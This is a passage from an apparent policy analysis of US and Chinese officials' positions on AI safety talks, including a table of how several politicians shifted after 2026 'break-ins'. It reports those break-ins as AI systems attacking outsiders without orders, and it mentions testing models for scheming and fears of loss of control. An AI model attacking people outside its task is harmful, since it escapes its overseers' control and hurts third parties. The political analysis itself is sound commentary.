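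Republicans who distrust China have talked less about Xi's words than about who gains from American caution. Trump thought the campaign against AI pleased only Beijing, and Johnson assumed that China would use any American pause to overtake the United States. Blumenthal, a Democrat, shares their distrust. Before the break-ins, he told Semafor that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and expected talks to involve theft of American technology. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported talks because China faced threats to its own society too. Blumenthal fears runaway AI at least as much as Lankford does, so fearing loss of control doesn't by itself make a senator want to negotiate.

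Officials in Washington and Beijing each think the other side talks about AI safety to get ahead. After Amodei called for a slower pace and for democracies to keep the largest possible lead, the Chinese Foreign Ministry objected to "narratives of threat". Beijing should have welcomed the call for a slower pace if Xi's warnings were a ploy to slow America down. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that China's government sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt by the United States "to assert its technological dominance".

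This evidence doesn't rule out a more modest suspicion, that Xi may believe what he says and still use the talks to win concessions on chips. Chinese experts quoted by the Global Times went straight from the leaders' friendly words to saying that Washington needed to undo its new restrictions.

Trump seems to read Xi in a third way. On the morning of their September meeting, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence exactly as it was and that China wanted the same, according to Financiarul. The public record supports him only on slowing down, which both governments had refused to do. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, also doubted that a coordinated slowdown was the right offer to China. She suggested smaller steps, such as sharing cybersecurity practices and holding technical talks between junior officials. The September agreement looks closer to her suggestions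 than to Khanna's treaty.

Neither government has yet made a significant sacrifice. Admitting foreign inspectors to a laboratory would be one, and an offer to do so would be much better evidence of Xi's or Trump's sincerity than another speech.

### Changed minds or changed words

The break-ins make it possible to compare some people's views before and after a real case of AI systems attacking outsiders without orders.

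| | Before July 2026 | From September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley | Bill to test models for scheming | Investigation of OpenAI and a hearing |
| Trump | Discussed "guardrails" with Xi in May | Called AI takeover a hoax, then signed the accord and agreed to the channel |
| Vance | Mocked "hand-wringing about safety" | Called requests for regulation a Trojan horse |
| Bessent | China getting ahead was the "biggest risk" | Shared risks need managing while the rivalry goes on |
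| Khanna | Pressed witnesses on Chinese copying of American models | Wanted a treaty against loss of control |
| Moolenaar | Chips and export controls | Import controls |

Khanna's position changed the most. In April he had been asking about distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of another company's model (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing*, 2026). But he had long wanted to talk to Beijing, so backing a treaty was politically easier for him than it would have been for Moolenaar. The break-ins gave Hawley and Blumenthal evidence for what they already believed.

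Bessent is the most interesting case because he is a senior official in a government that wants to win. He made his remark about the biggest risk in June, two days before Senator Jim Banks called the race a moral one (Quaggin, 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*). By November he was arranging to warn Beijing about American accidents. This was a substantive change, because a working channel would oblige officials to admit failures to a rival. But he did not suggest that America build anything more slowly, and his government tightened the chip rules that same month.

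Trump became more scornful of the danger after the break-ins, yet his government took its few steps against it in those same weeks. He may have wanted to calm voters before the election without conceding that the warnings were right. Or he may regard the steps as harmless because none of them can stop an American company.

Policy is an imperfect sign of what people believe, however. Before July, an official might have thought that racing carried a 5% risk of a catastrophic loss of control, and that slowing down carried a 25% risk of Chinese domination, which he considers equally bad. If he decides that the break-ins were four times as likely if racing would lead to that loss of control than if it wouldn't, his 5% rises to about 17%. That is a large change, but he still wants to race because 17% is less than 25%. The figures are invented, but an official like this would sound more worried,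 ask for a hotline and oppose a pause, much as Bessent did.

A second incident that was equally strong evidence would bring his estimate to about 46%, and he would want to slow down. A repeat of the same kind of break-in would probably be weaker evidence, because he would already expect it.
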